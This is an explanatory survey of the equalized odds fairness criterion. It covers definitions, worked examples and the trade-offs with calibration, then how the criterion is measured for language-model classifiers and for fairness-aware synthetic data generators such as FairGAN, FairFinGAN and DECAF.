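# Equalized odds for generative models, and how to measure it when sensitive attributes are unknown

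## What equalized odds requires, and where generative models come in

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the statistical models that banks, employers, courts and hospitals use to sort people into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". A classifier satisfies equalized odds when it makes each kind of error at the same rate in every social group. For example, people who would repay a loan must be equally likely to be refused one, whatever their race or sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion under that name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and it has since become a standard measure in research on fair classification.

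Generative models produce records, text or images instead of decisions about people, so they have no such error rates of their own. Applying equalized odds to them requires identifying a classification step, and the meaning of the resulting number depends on where that step occurs.

### The definitions

The criterion involves three quantities for each person. Y is the true outcome (whether the borrower in fact repays), Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and A is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups under comparison. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as independence of Ŷ and A given Y. Put less formally: among people with the same true outcome, knowing someone's group gives no further information about the prediction. When all three quantities take only two values, the condition becomes a pair of equations, one for y = 1 and one for y = 0:

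P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

For y = 1, each side is a true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly positive people whom the classifier marks positive. For y = 0, each side is a false positive rate (FPR), the share of truly negative people it marks positive. The TPR gap and the FPR gap are the differences in these rates between two groups, and equalized odds holds when both gaps are zero.

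Equal opportunity, a weaker condition from the same paper, requires only equal true positive rates, on the view that how people who deserve the good outcome fare matters most. Hardt and colleagues treat Y = 1 as favorable, such as repaying a loan. In work on crime, Y = 1 usually means reoffending, so the people who deserve release are counted in the false positive rate instead. Swapping the labels therefore changes what equal opportunity requires, but not what equalized odds requires.

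Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions in every group, regardless of Y. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. Demographic parity also forbids a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in Y, whereas equalized odds always permits one.

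### A worked example, and the conflict with calibration

Suppose a classifier screens two groups of 200 applicants for a course. Group A has 100 qualified people and 100 unqualified. The classifier accepts 80 of the qualified and 20 of the unqualified, for a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. Group B has 50 qualified people and 150 unqualified. The classifier accepts 30 of the qualified and 15 of the unqualified, for a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.10. The TPR gap is 0.20 and the FPR gap is 0.10, so equalized odds fails. Demographic parity fails too, since the classifier accepts 50% of group A and 22.5% of group B.

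If the classifier instead has the same true and false positive rates for group B as for group A, it accepts 40 of the 50 qualified people in group B and 30 of the 150 unqualified, and equalized odds holds. Selection rates still differ, at 0.50 for group A and 0.35 for group B, because fewer people in group B are qualified. In group A, 80 of the 100 accepted applicants are qualified, or 80%. In group B, 40 of the 70 are, or 57%, down from 67% before the change. An admissions officer who knows this has reason to trust the classifier's acceptances less for applicants in group B.

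A cleverer adjustment would not help. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly positive. Then

odds that a positive decision is right = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

The odds that an accepted person is qualified are 1 × 4 in group A, a probability of 80%, and 1/3 × 4 in group B, a probability of 57%. Equalized odds makes the second factor, TPR/FPR, the same in both groups, so any difference in base rates makes acceptance a less reliable sign of qualification in the group with the lower base rate. To reach 80% in group B while keeping its TPR at 0.80, the classifier would have to accept only 10 of the 150 unqualified people in that group, an FPR of 0.067 compared with 0.20 in group A.

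This is a version of a well-known conflict with calibration. A risk score is calibrated across groups when, among people with the same score, the same share turn out positive in each group. For a yes-or-no decision, the counterpart is that a positive decision is equally likely to be right in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration and balanced errors can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the version for decisions, which the example follows. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) can require both calibration and equal error rates because it applies them to separate outputs, calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them. For a single output,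 Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, could reconcile calibration only with a relaxed form of equalized odds, and only by replacing some of the better-predicted group's scores, chosen at random, with that group's average.

The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that it had a higher false positive rate for black defendants. The tool's developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both races. The formula shows that both claims can be true. Which measure should count depends on what the decision is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours equal false positive rates for detention decisions, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It says a doctor who reads a clinical score against one threshold needs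 calibration.

Equalized odds is also hard to combine with demographic parity. A group's selection rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. The classifier then accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this to the features a model learns from, showing that when base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome removes all predictive signal.

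### Summary numbers

Papers often combine the two gaps into one number, using different methods. The table applies the common methods to the original example and to a second case, in which group A keeps its rates (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.20) but group B has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40. Differences are group B minus group A.

| Summary number | Original example | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| TPR difference, FPR difference | −0.20, −0.10 | −0.20, +0.20 |
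| Larger absolute gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Signed average odds difference | −0.15 | 0 |

The signed average can miss a difference in accuracy between groups. In the second case, the classifier rejects more of group B's qualified people and accepts more of its unqualified ones, so it is worse at judging group B. Yet the signed average is exactly zero, because the two differences have opposite signs and cancel. When the classifier is more lenient towards one group, the differences share a sign and the signed average is nonzero.

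Papers differ in how they combine the TPR and FPR gaps, even among the versions in which the gaps cannot cancel. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) uses the larger gap, as does *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), which takes this definition from the fairlearn software library. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean absolute gap, and *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses the sum. A value of 0.10 can therefore describe quite different classifiers in different papers. The abbreviation "EOD" is also ambiguous, since it means equalized odds in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) but equal opportunity difference, which is the TPR gap alone, in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. Reporting both gaps with their signs avoids these ambiguities.

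### Repairing a classifier after training

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to make an existing classifier satisfy equalized odds without retraining it. Their post-processing method changes some of the classifier's decisions at random, at rates that depend on the group. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, there are only four probabilities to choose: for each group, the probability of a final yes for someone the classifier accepted and for someone it rejected. Each group's final TPR and FPR are linear in these probabilities, and so is the expected loss from errors. Minimizing that loss while equalizing both rates across groups is therefore a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

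For the 400 applicants above, with all errors weighted equally, the solution keeps each acceptance in group A with probability 0.78 and keeps every rejection. In group B it keeps every acceptance and changes each rejection to an acceptance with probability 0.0625. Both groups end up with a TPR of 0.625 and an FPR of 0.156. Errors rise from 75 to about 95. Qualified members of group A bear most of the harm, as their chance of acceptance falls from 0.80 to 0.625, while qualified members of group B gain only 2.5 percentage points.

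Hardt and colleagues accept this levelling down. They write that under equalized odds, a classifier must treat everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify, and they see an advantage in this because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on that group. They estimated the effect on profit using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender would keep 99.3% of the maximum profit with one cutoff for all races, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. More recently, Li and colleagues applied a post-processing method that equalizes error rates to four conventional classifiers on the COMPAS data. The average TPR gap by race fell from 0.236 to 0.022, and the FPR gap, which can be calculated from their two published measures, fell from 0.278 to 0.038. Accuracy fell from 0.646 to 0.605.

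The linear program's coefficients come from the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, meaning how often each of their eight combinations occurs. Separate tables of decisions by group and decisions by outcome would not be enough, because neither shows how often the classifier accepts qualified members of group B. The data must therefore include all three values for the same people. Once the four probabilities are fixed, the method needs only the original decision and the person's group. Measuring the gaps also requires all three values, and A is often missing.

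### Objections

All of the above treats Y as the true outcome, but in practice Y is the recorded outcome, which can be biased. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of arrests. Among Americans who commit the same offence, police arrest black and white people at different rates, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that black defendants pose. Equalizing the model's error rates against arrest records would not correct this, because the records themselves are biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution beyond choosing outcomes less prone to this bias, such as arrests for violent crime.

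They also argue that unequal error rates need not indicate unfair treatment even when Y is accurate. Suppose the best available evidence puts every applicant's chance of being qualified at either 80% or 20%, and a college accepts exactly those at 80%. Group A has 100 people at each level. Group B has 50 at the higher level and 150 at the lower. The college applies the same standard to everybody, yet the TPR is 0.80 in group A and 0.57 in group B, and the FPR is 0.20 and 0.08. These gaps arise only because the groups have different proportions of people at each level. To close them, the college would have to accept some people at 20% or refuse some at 80%, depending on their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates average over everyone on one side of a cutoff, whereas they think fairness depends on where the cutoff lies. *Causal Equal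 Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a similar case from philosophy, due to Beigang, in which false conviction rates are higher among Muslims than among Christians in one county and lower in another, so by this criterion the trial system would be biased against both groups.

This objection is strong against treating every gap as an injustice, but weaker against using gaps as a warning, because the "best available evidence" may be poorer for one group, and a decision maker can often improve it.

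Hardt and colleagues raise the remaining objection themselves. They call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on Ŷ, A and Y, and not on the features behind the prediction or how those features came about. They construct two cases to show why this is a limitation. In one, a feature such as a driving record is related to group membership only through the true outcome, and the most accurate score uses both the feature and group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other, wealth determines who repays, wealth differs between groups, and the most accurate score uses wealth alone. Most people would judge these cases differently. With suitable numbers, however, the joint distribution of score, group and outcome is identical in both, so no test that uses only those three can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues conclude that equalized odds cannot prove a predictor fair or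 unfair. They offer it as a way to find and measure concerns, which people who know the domain then need to investigate.

### What a generator is, and four ways to apply the criterion

A generative model, or generator, approximates the probability distribution of its training data and draws new samples from it. A generator trained on a bank's loan file outputs rows for borrowers who do not exist, each with a plausible combination of income, age and repayment history. Image generators do the same with pictures, usually starting from a written description, and language models do it with text. A sample is not right or wrong in the way that a prediction is, because there is no real outcome to compare it with. For an invented borrower, the generator fills in the "repaid" value along with all the others.

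Equalized odds needs a prediction, a group and a true outcome, and these can come from different places.

More methods exist for training a classifier on the generator's output than for any other use. For example, a hospital that cannot share its patient records might release synthetic ones, and an outside team might build a risk model from them. The gaps to measure are then the classifier's, and the sound way to measure them is to train it on synthetic data and test it on real data. If the generator has distorted the relation between group and outcome, the classifier learns this, and test records from the same generator would hide the distortion because they contain it too. Measuring how much of a gap the generator caused also requires a comparison with the same learning algorithm trained on the real records.

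Generated data can also be used to test a classifier trained elsewhere. This is attractive when the real test data lack the sensitive attribute or include very few people from one group. The generator must reproduce how features vary among, say, qualified members of group B, and it may well fail if it was trained on few such people. It doesn't have to get the size of each group right, because each error rate is calculated within a single group and outcome.

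Other researchers judge a generator by its samples. For example, they generate a thousand pictures of doctors and count how many show women, or compare picture quality between groups. These samples have no true outcome, so equalized odds does not apply literally, and terms such as "generative odds" extend it by analogy.

Finally, a language model can make the yes-or-no decision itself, based on a prompt that describes a real applicant. The definition of equalized odds then applies unchanged, with the model's answer as Ŷ and with A and Y taken from the applicant's record.

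### Language models as classifiers

Li and colleagues ran this last kind of test on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They turned each row into a sentence and asked several language models for a prediction. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was right 83.3% of the time without seeing any examples. Its TPR gap between men and women was 0.316 and its FPR gap was 0.138. Four conventional classifiers, trained on the dataset with no attempt at fairness, averaged 84.9% accuracy with gaps of 0.096 and 0.076. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee similar gaps, and the COMPAS results show this more starkly. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, was about as accurate as the conventional classifiers (64.3% against 64.6%), but its TPR gap by race was 0.778 and its FPR gap was 0.468, while the classifiers' gaps were 0.236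 and 0.278.

Earlier work had reported better fairness for language models, and Li and colleagues attribute much of this to test sets with equal numbers from every group and outcome. They compared such balanced sets with random samples of the same size, 512 people. Their explanation is convincing for demographic parity, where the gap between men and women, averaged over eight prompting methods, rose from 0.074 in the balanced sets to 0.162 in the random ones. Error rates within a group and outcome should not depend on the mix, though, and the TPR gap between men and women hardly changed (0.093 balanced, 0.089 random). By race, however, the TPR gap nearly doubled, from 0.090 to 0.172. Chance may account for a good part of that increase, because a random sample of 512 contains few high earners from the smaller racial group, and the absolute gap tends to be overestimated when a rate is based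 on so few people.

Even with large samples, the verdict can depend on how the model is run and how the records are weighted. Zhang and Chu had Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, predict from census answers whether 20,000 Californians had a job. The larger of the two gaps between men and women was 0.0515, just above their tolerance of 0.05. Its 95% interval ran from 0.033 to 0.070, which includes values on both sides of the tolerance, so the interval is a better guide than the verdict alone. They then ran the model in a lower-precision number format that companies commonly use to reduce computing costs. The share of people it predicted to be employed rose from 45% to 54%, and the gap fell to 0.0394, a pass. The interval for the change in the gap includes zero, so there is no good evidence that the lower-precision format is fairer. Weighting the records to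 represent the state's population reduced the original gap to 0.0353, also a pass.

Some studies measure only part of the criterion. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used Llama models to predict which of four levels of housing each of 471 homeless clients would reach, and compared true positive rates for each level. For a fine-tuned model, adding summaries of outreach workers' notes reduced the largest gap between any group's rate and the overall rate from 0.209 to 0.097. The test set held only 15% of the clients, about 70 people spread over four outcomes and several groups, so the improvement is suggestive at most.

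Post-processing also works for language models, including commercial ones whose inner workings users can't access. Hardt and colleagues' method requires knowing each new person's group. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, avoid this by asking the model to predict both the outcome and the group, then training a small classifier on the resulting probabilities under a fairness constraint. The training examples must still include the true group.

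Many of the best-known audits of language models in hiring instead change the name on a CV, keep the rest, and see whether the score changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used this design and found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured applicants with white-sounding names by about two percentage points and that the direction reversed in later models. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found no statistically significant effect on average scores or ranks for two GPT-6 models. A model that passes such a test can still violate equalized odds, for instance if CVs from one group are less informative about who would do the job well. The CVs that Ul Haq and colleagues used for their bias test have no labels showing who suited the job, so they could not be used to calculate error rates.

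## Generators trained to yield fair classifiers: from FairGAN to FairFinGAN

An organization that releases synthetic records usually can't control what people train on them. If the records reproduce an unfair relation between group and outcome, every recipient has to notice and correct it. Several research teams have therefore tried to build the correction into the generator, so that an ordinary classifier trained on its output treats groups fairly. Most started from a generative adversarial network (GAN) and added to its training objective.

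A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into synthetic records, and the discriminator estimates whether a record is real. Training updates the discriminator to improve its estimates and the generator to make them worse. If training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the generated records follow the distribution of the real ones, including any relation between group and outcome.

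### FairGAN and Fairness GAN

Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, added a second discriminator, which predicts a generated record's group from its features and outcome. The generator's objective now also rewards records on which this prediction fails. With the best possible discriminators, the generator minimizes, up to a constant,

2 × JSD(real, generated) + 2λ × JSD(generated group 1, generated group 0)

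JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. λ is the weight on fairness. If the groups differ in the real data, the two terms cannot both be zero, so the generator can make its groups alike only by producing less realistic data.

Xu and Zhang tested this on the Adult income data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and with classifiers that do not use the sex column. A linear classifier trained on the real records predicted a high income more often for men than for women, with a gap of 0.178 between the two rates. When the same kind of classifier was trained on FairGAN's records and tested on real people, the gap was 0.046, and accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 82.2%. However, the gap's standard deviation over five generated datasets was 0.042, almost as large as the gap itself.

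All of these figures concern demographic parity. Xu and Zhang left equalized odds to future work, and their objective conflicts with it. In the real Adult data, the share of high earners differs between the sexes by 0.199. With base rates this unequal, a useful classifier must move further from equalized odds as FairGAN gets closer to its target.

*Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) came closer. Its generator produces an image together with an outcome, and an auxiliary network infers the group from the outcome alone. The generator's loss is higher when this inference succeeds. The equal opportunity version multiplies this part of the loss by the generated outcome, so that it counts only for samples with a positive label. This is meant to mirror the condition "given Y = 1" in the definition. However, the loss includes no classifier's predictions and therefore no true positive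 rate (TPR), so it can affect the TPR gap only indirectly.

The classifiers were tested on held-out real images. One dataset, CelebA, has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the outcome is whether paid annotators marked the face as attractive. The equal opportunity version reduced the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women from 0.30 to 0.23, and the gap in false positive rate from 0.31 to 0.26. The TPR gap narrowed because the rate fell more for women, from 0.88 to 0.79, than for men, from 0.58 to 0.56. The overall error rate rose from 20% to 27%. The demographic parity version, which has no condition on the label, reduced the TPR gap by just as much, so the improvement on this dataset is hard to attribute to the conditioning. On a set of hand-drawn sketches, however, the equal opportunity version reduced the TPR gap and the parity version did not.

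Sattigeri and colleagues also left equalized odds for later, but the FairGAN team took it up within a year. In *FairGAN+*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues argue that generating fair data is not enough to achieve equalized odds, because the criterion concerns a classifier's predictions. They therefore train a classifier alongside the generator and add a third discriminator, which predicts the group from the classifier's output and the true outcome. If the best possible discriminator predicts the group no better than it could from the true outcome alone, the classifier's output is independent of group given that outcome, which is equalized odds. This assurance applies only to the classifier trained with the generator, not to other classifiers trained on the generated data.

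### Why fairness on generated data may not carry over

For comparison, Xu and Zhang included a deliberately naive generator that imitates the real features and outcomes but fills in the sex column at random. A linear classifier trained on its records had a parity gap of 0.002 when tested on more records from the same generator, but a gap of 0.158 when tested on real people, hardly better than the 0.178 from training on real data.

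The same thing happens with equalized odds. Suppose a lender's records contain equal numbers of men and women, and half of each sex repay. Among those who repay, 80% of the men and 50% of the women have a steady job. Among those who default, 20% of each sex do. A classifier that approves people with steady jobs has a TPR of 0.80 for men and 0.50 for women. If a generator copies the jobs and outcomes perfectly but assigns sex at random, 65% of the generated repayers labeled as men and 65% of those labeled as women have steady jobs. The TPR gap on the generated records is then zero, but only because the sex labels are meaningless. The best classifier for these records still approves people with steady jobs, so it approves only half of the real women who repay.

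This problem also affects generators trained to be fair. Rajabi and Garibay (2022), in *TabFairGAN*, trained a generator in two phases, first for realism and then with a penalty on the gap in positive outcomes between the generated groups. Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, reproduced some of this work and then tested the resulting classifiers on real records. For most penalty settings, the generated data had a low parity gap, but classifiers trained on it could still have a high one. The exceptions were very small penalties, which left the generated data unfair as well, and very large ones, which made the generator produce little except the most common outcome.

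### FairFinGAN

*FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps TabFairGAN's two phases but includes a classifier's errors in the penalty. The generator is intended for financial data and has two versions, one for demographic parity and one for equalized odds (FairFinGAN-EOd). Both use a Wasserstein GAN, in which a network called the critic replaces the discriminator and gives each record a realism score instead of a probability.

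1. Train a classifier H, a small neural network, on the real records. H does not change after this.
2. For 150 passes through the data, train the critic and the generator in the ordinary way, with four critic updates for each generator update.
3. For another 50 passes, continue training the critic, but after each round generate a batch of records, run H on them, and update the generator with the loss below.

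Loss = −(1/m) Σᵢ C(dᵢ) + λ Σ_{y = 0, 1} | mean(Iᵢ where aᵢ = 0, yᵢ = y) − mean(Iᵢ where aᵢ = 1, yᵢ = y) |

Here m is the number of generated records in the batch, and C(dᵢ) is the critic's score for record dᵢ. The generator produces each record's group aᵢ and outcome yᵢ. Iᵢ is H's prediction, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 so that the training algorithm can calculate how small changes to the record would affect it. For y = 1, the difference between the two means is H's TPR gap on the generated records, and for y = 0 it is H's FPR gap. The weight λ is 0.5. The parity version uses the same loss without splitting the records by outcome.

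This is the first loss in the series that contains the quantities in the definition of equalized odds and acts on the data. But it measures them for H on generated people, and the generator can change only the people, not H. In the lending example, H approves people with steady jobs and has a TPR gap of 0.30. The generator can remove the gap by giving steady jobs to 80% of the women who repay instead of 50%. A new classifier trained on these records learns the same rule, but half of the real women who repay still do not have steady jobs, so the gap on real people is 0.30 again. The penalty may do better with many features, since the generator might weaken the link between the outcome and the features that disadvantage one group, but the loss does not require it to.

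Le Quy and colleagues compared FairFinGAN with TabFairGAN and with CTGAN, a widely used tabular data generator with no fairness term. They used five datasets with between 1,000 and about 60,000 records, and trained four kinds of classifier on each generator's output: logistic regression, a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. Their equalized odds measure is the sum of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, so it can exceed 1. The table shows their results averaged over the four classifiers.

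| Dataset and attribute | Gap sum, real data | CTGAN | TabFairGAN | FairFinGAN-EOd | Accuracy, real data | Accuracy, FairFinGAN-EOd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.034 | 0.102 | 0.786 | 0.744 |
| Adult, race | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.404 | 0.040 | 0.789 | 0.745 |
| Credit card, sex | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.760 | 0.782 |
| Credit card, age | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.759 | 0.776 |
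| Credit scoring, sex | 0.029 | 0.113 | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.993 | 0.904 |
| Credit scoring, age | 0.044 | 0.097 | 0.231 | 0.142 | 0.993 | 0.897 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.319 | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.192 | 0.814 | 0.855 |
| German credit, sex | 0.104 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.639 | 0.600 |

Le Quy and colleagues conclude that FairFinGAN reduces bias while keeping the data useful, and that it outperforms existing GAN-based generators. Their equalized odds results support a much weaker claim. FairFinGAN-EOd has a smaller average gap than the real data in three of the eight rows, and one of those, German credit, is close to a tie. Counting each classifier separately, it improves on the real data in 14 of 32 cases. It usually beats TabFairGAN, but CTGAN, which has no fairness term, has a smaller average gap than FairFinGAN-EOd in five rows. The Dutch census is the clear success, because the gap is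 smaller than with the real data for all four classifiers and accuracy is also higher.

Some of the smallest gaps are uninformative, because a classifier that gives everybody the same answer satisfies equalized odds perfectly. On the credit card data, the neural network predicts that almost nobody will default, so its gap is about 0.001 whether it is trained on real or generated records.

These degenerate cases also help show whether the classifiers were tested on real or synthetic records. Le Quy and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation, in which a classifier trains on four fifths of a dataset and predicts the rest, but they do not mention a separate test set of real records. Logistic regression trained on CTGAN's version of the German credit data has TPR and FPR gaps of exactly zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it gives everyone the same prediction. Its accuracy therefore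 equals the share of test records with the outcome it predicts. In the real German data, that share could be at most 70%, yet the published accuracy is 81%. The test records must therefore have been synthetic. That would also explain how training on synthetic Dutch census data could give higher accuracy than training on the census itself, since a generator can produce records that are easier to predict than real ones.

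If so, the table shows how evenly classifiers treat generated people. The results of Xu and Zhang's naive generator and of Eitan and colleagues give reason to doubt that the gaps are similar for real applicants. The code is public, so anyone with the original datasets could measure those gaps.

### Defining fair data through its labels

One reply to the carry-over problem is that it comes from expecting a dataset to guarantee more than it can. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024), in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that no training data can stop a user from building a classifier that accepts only men. They therefore drop the aim, which they attribute to FairGAN, of making every classifier trained on the data fair. They propose instead that a publisher generate data on which the most accurate classifier is also fair, so that a user who seeks only accuracy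 gets a fair classifier. To do this, they look for the distribution closest to the real one whose outcomes meet the fairness condition. For demographic parity, the groups in the generated data must have equal shares of positive outcomes.

Three propositions support this. If the generated outcomes satisfy parity and a classifier predicts them with few errors, the classifier is also close to parity on generated data. If the generated distribution is close to the real one, the classifier stays fairly accurate on real data, and its parity gap on real data is close to its gap on generated data.

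The conditions are demanding. In the first proposition, the allowed gap grows by at least four times the error rate, so a classifier that is wrong on 17% of records, which is typical for Adult, could have a gap of 0.68 without contradicting it. The closeness condition also conflicts with removing a gap from the outcomes, which requires moving away from the real distribution. If the group sizes stay the same, a generator that removes a gap of 0.199 must move so far that the third proposition's limit on the real gap is at least 0.199. Classifiers trained on the real Adult data already have slightly smaller gaps than that. Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate classifier may not exist, and suggest proving similar results for the best achievable one.

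The experiments are more encouraging. On Adult, logistic regression trained on real data had a parity gap of 0.187 and an AUC of 0.885. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Their method, with a moderate penalty, reduced the gap to 0.022 and the AUC to 0.833. FairGAN's data gave a similar gap, 0.029, but a lower AUC, 0.774. However, as the penalty increased, so did the direct influence of sex on the predictions. At the highest penalty in their main comparison, changing only each person's recorded sex moved the average prediction by 0.217, compared with 0.065 for a classifier trained on real data. The classifier had learned to offset differences in the other features by treating men and women differently, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

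None of this extends to equalized odds. Abroshan, Khalili and Elliott note in *Counterfactual Fairness in Synthetic Data Generation*, a 2022 workshop version of the work, that one cannot impose equal opportunity on the labels because it depends on the downstream task. The same is true of equalized odds. A dataset has no predictions Ŷ, and replacing Ŷ with Y in the definition gives "Y is independent of A given Y", which is true of every dataset. Equalized-odds gaps come from a classifier's mistakes, and how these are distributed across groups depends on the features and the learning algorithm as much as on the labels.

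### Cutting causal links: DECAF

DECAF, which van Breugel and colleagues published in 2021, changes the generator's structure instead of its loss. It needs a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each column to the columns it influences. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) explain how it works in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*. DECAF gives each column its own small network, which takes as input only the columns with arrows into it, and trains these networks on the unmodified real data. It applies the fairness step when it generates records. To cut the arrow from sex to income, for example, it gives the income network a randomly drawn sex instead of the one in the record.

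The fairness criterion determines which arrows to cut. Fairness through unawareness removes only the direct arrow from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. Demographic parity removes every path between them. Conditional fairness keeps paths through columns that the publisher considers legitimate. For example, the publisher might allow education to affect a hiring decision through a résumé, but not allow race to affect a loan through a postcode. Equalized odds is not one of the options and would be difficult to add, because the graph contains the outcome but not the predictions of a future classifier.

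Golob and colleagues applied the same cuts to ten generators, including GANs, diffusion models (which generate data by gradually removing noise) and TabPFN, a model pretrained for tabular data. Across 2,640 runs on Adult and COMPAS, they trained classifiers on the output and measured the demographic parity gap on data from real people not used in training. The cuts reduced the gap in every family of generators. They also measured the balance of positive and negative rates and report that it improved, but they published effects only for demographic parity.

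They found that the variation between random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, "rivals the fairness effects themselves". They therefore compared each run that used a cut with a run that had the same dataset, generator, choice of columns, privacy setting and seed, but no cut. Even then, some effects remained unclear. For causal GANs on COMPAS, the conditional fairness cut changed the gap by −0.035, with a 95% margin of 0.038.

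Golob and colleagues don't separately report the variation between seeds, but other experiments suggest its size. When Abroshan and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on Adult ten times, with a new split of the data each time, the parity gap averaged 0.052 with a standard deviation of 0.055. A single run could therefore have made a generator with no fairness term look almost perfectly fair. Le Quy and colleagues report no standard deviation for FairFinGAN. On Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute, its advantage over the real data is 0.008, which is far too small to interpret without knowing how much the results vary between runs.

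In a further experiment on 11 datasets, Golob and colleagues took records generated without any cut and randomly scrambled the outcomes until classifiers lost as much AUC as they would have with the cut. With TabPFN, this noise alone closed 98% of the gap that the demographic parity cut closes, and 82% of the gap that the conditional fairness cut closes. With diffusion models, the figures were 96% and 75%. So making the data worse would have produced most of the apparent gain in fairness. Equalized odds has the same problem, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group. A smaller gap is therefore impressive only if accuracy holds up, or if the gap is smaller than noise alone would produce at the same accuracy.

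One practical reason to intervene in the generator is that recipients of the data can drop or alter a correction applied afterwards, whereas the effect of a cut in the generator is already in the data. However, correcting the classifier can work better. In a benchmark on COMPAS with data from one of the privacy-preserving generators, post-processing for equalized odds left a parity gap of 0.023, compared with 0.148 for the demographic parity cut and 0.190 with no correction. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers in the benchmark were barely more accurate than always predicting the most common outcome.

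### A ready-made score

SDMetrics, an open-source library for evaluating synthetic data, includes a score for the test that several of these studies lack. The documentation for SDV's *EqualizedOddsImprovement* describes the calculation. It trains one classifier on the real records and another on the synthetic ones, then tests both on the same held-out real people. The fairness of each classifier is 1 minus the larger of its absolute TPR and FPR gaps, and the score is

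score = (fairness from synthetic data − fairness from real data)/2 + 0.5

A score of 0.5 means that the classifier trained on synthetic data is exactly as fair as the one trained on real data, whether both have TPR gaps of 0.40 or no gaps at all. A score above 0.5 means that the synthetic data reduced the larger gap, and a score below 0.5 means that they increased it. Each 0.01 on the scale corresponds to a change of 0.02 in the gap. A score of 1 is possible only if the classifier trained on real data was as unfair as it could be. If that classifier had a gap of 0.10, the highest possible score is 0.55, which would mean that the synthetic data eliminated the gap.

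The example in the documentation has a score of 0.507. The larger gap, in true positive rates between Asian applicants and everyone else, fell from 0.114 to 0.100. The test set contains only 25 Asian applicants with a positive outcome, so one more correct prediction among them would change their true positive rate by 0.04, nearly three times the improvement. The score also leaves out accuracy, so a generator would get the highest score if classifiers trained on its data approved everybody. The library returns the counts of right and wrong predictions in each group, from which a user can calculate both gaps and the accuracy. According to SDV, the held-out people must also not have been part of the generator's training data, because the synthetic records could then leak patterns from the test set into the classifier.

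## Adding synthetic records for under-represented groups

A generator can also add synthetic records to a dataset without changing the real ones, which is called augmentation. If a dataset contains few women with high incomes, an analyst can generate more records like theirs and train the classifier on the real and synthetic records together. The generator's training needs no fairness penalty, and the analyst only has to decide which kinds of record to add and how many. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) work out when augmentation narrows the TPR gap. They leave equalized odds to future work, which matters because the same records can widen the FPR gap.

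### How imbalance moves the decision boundary

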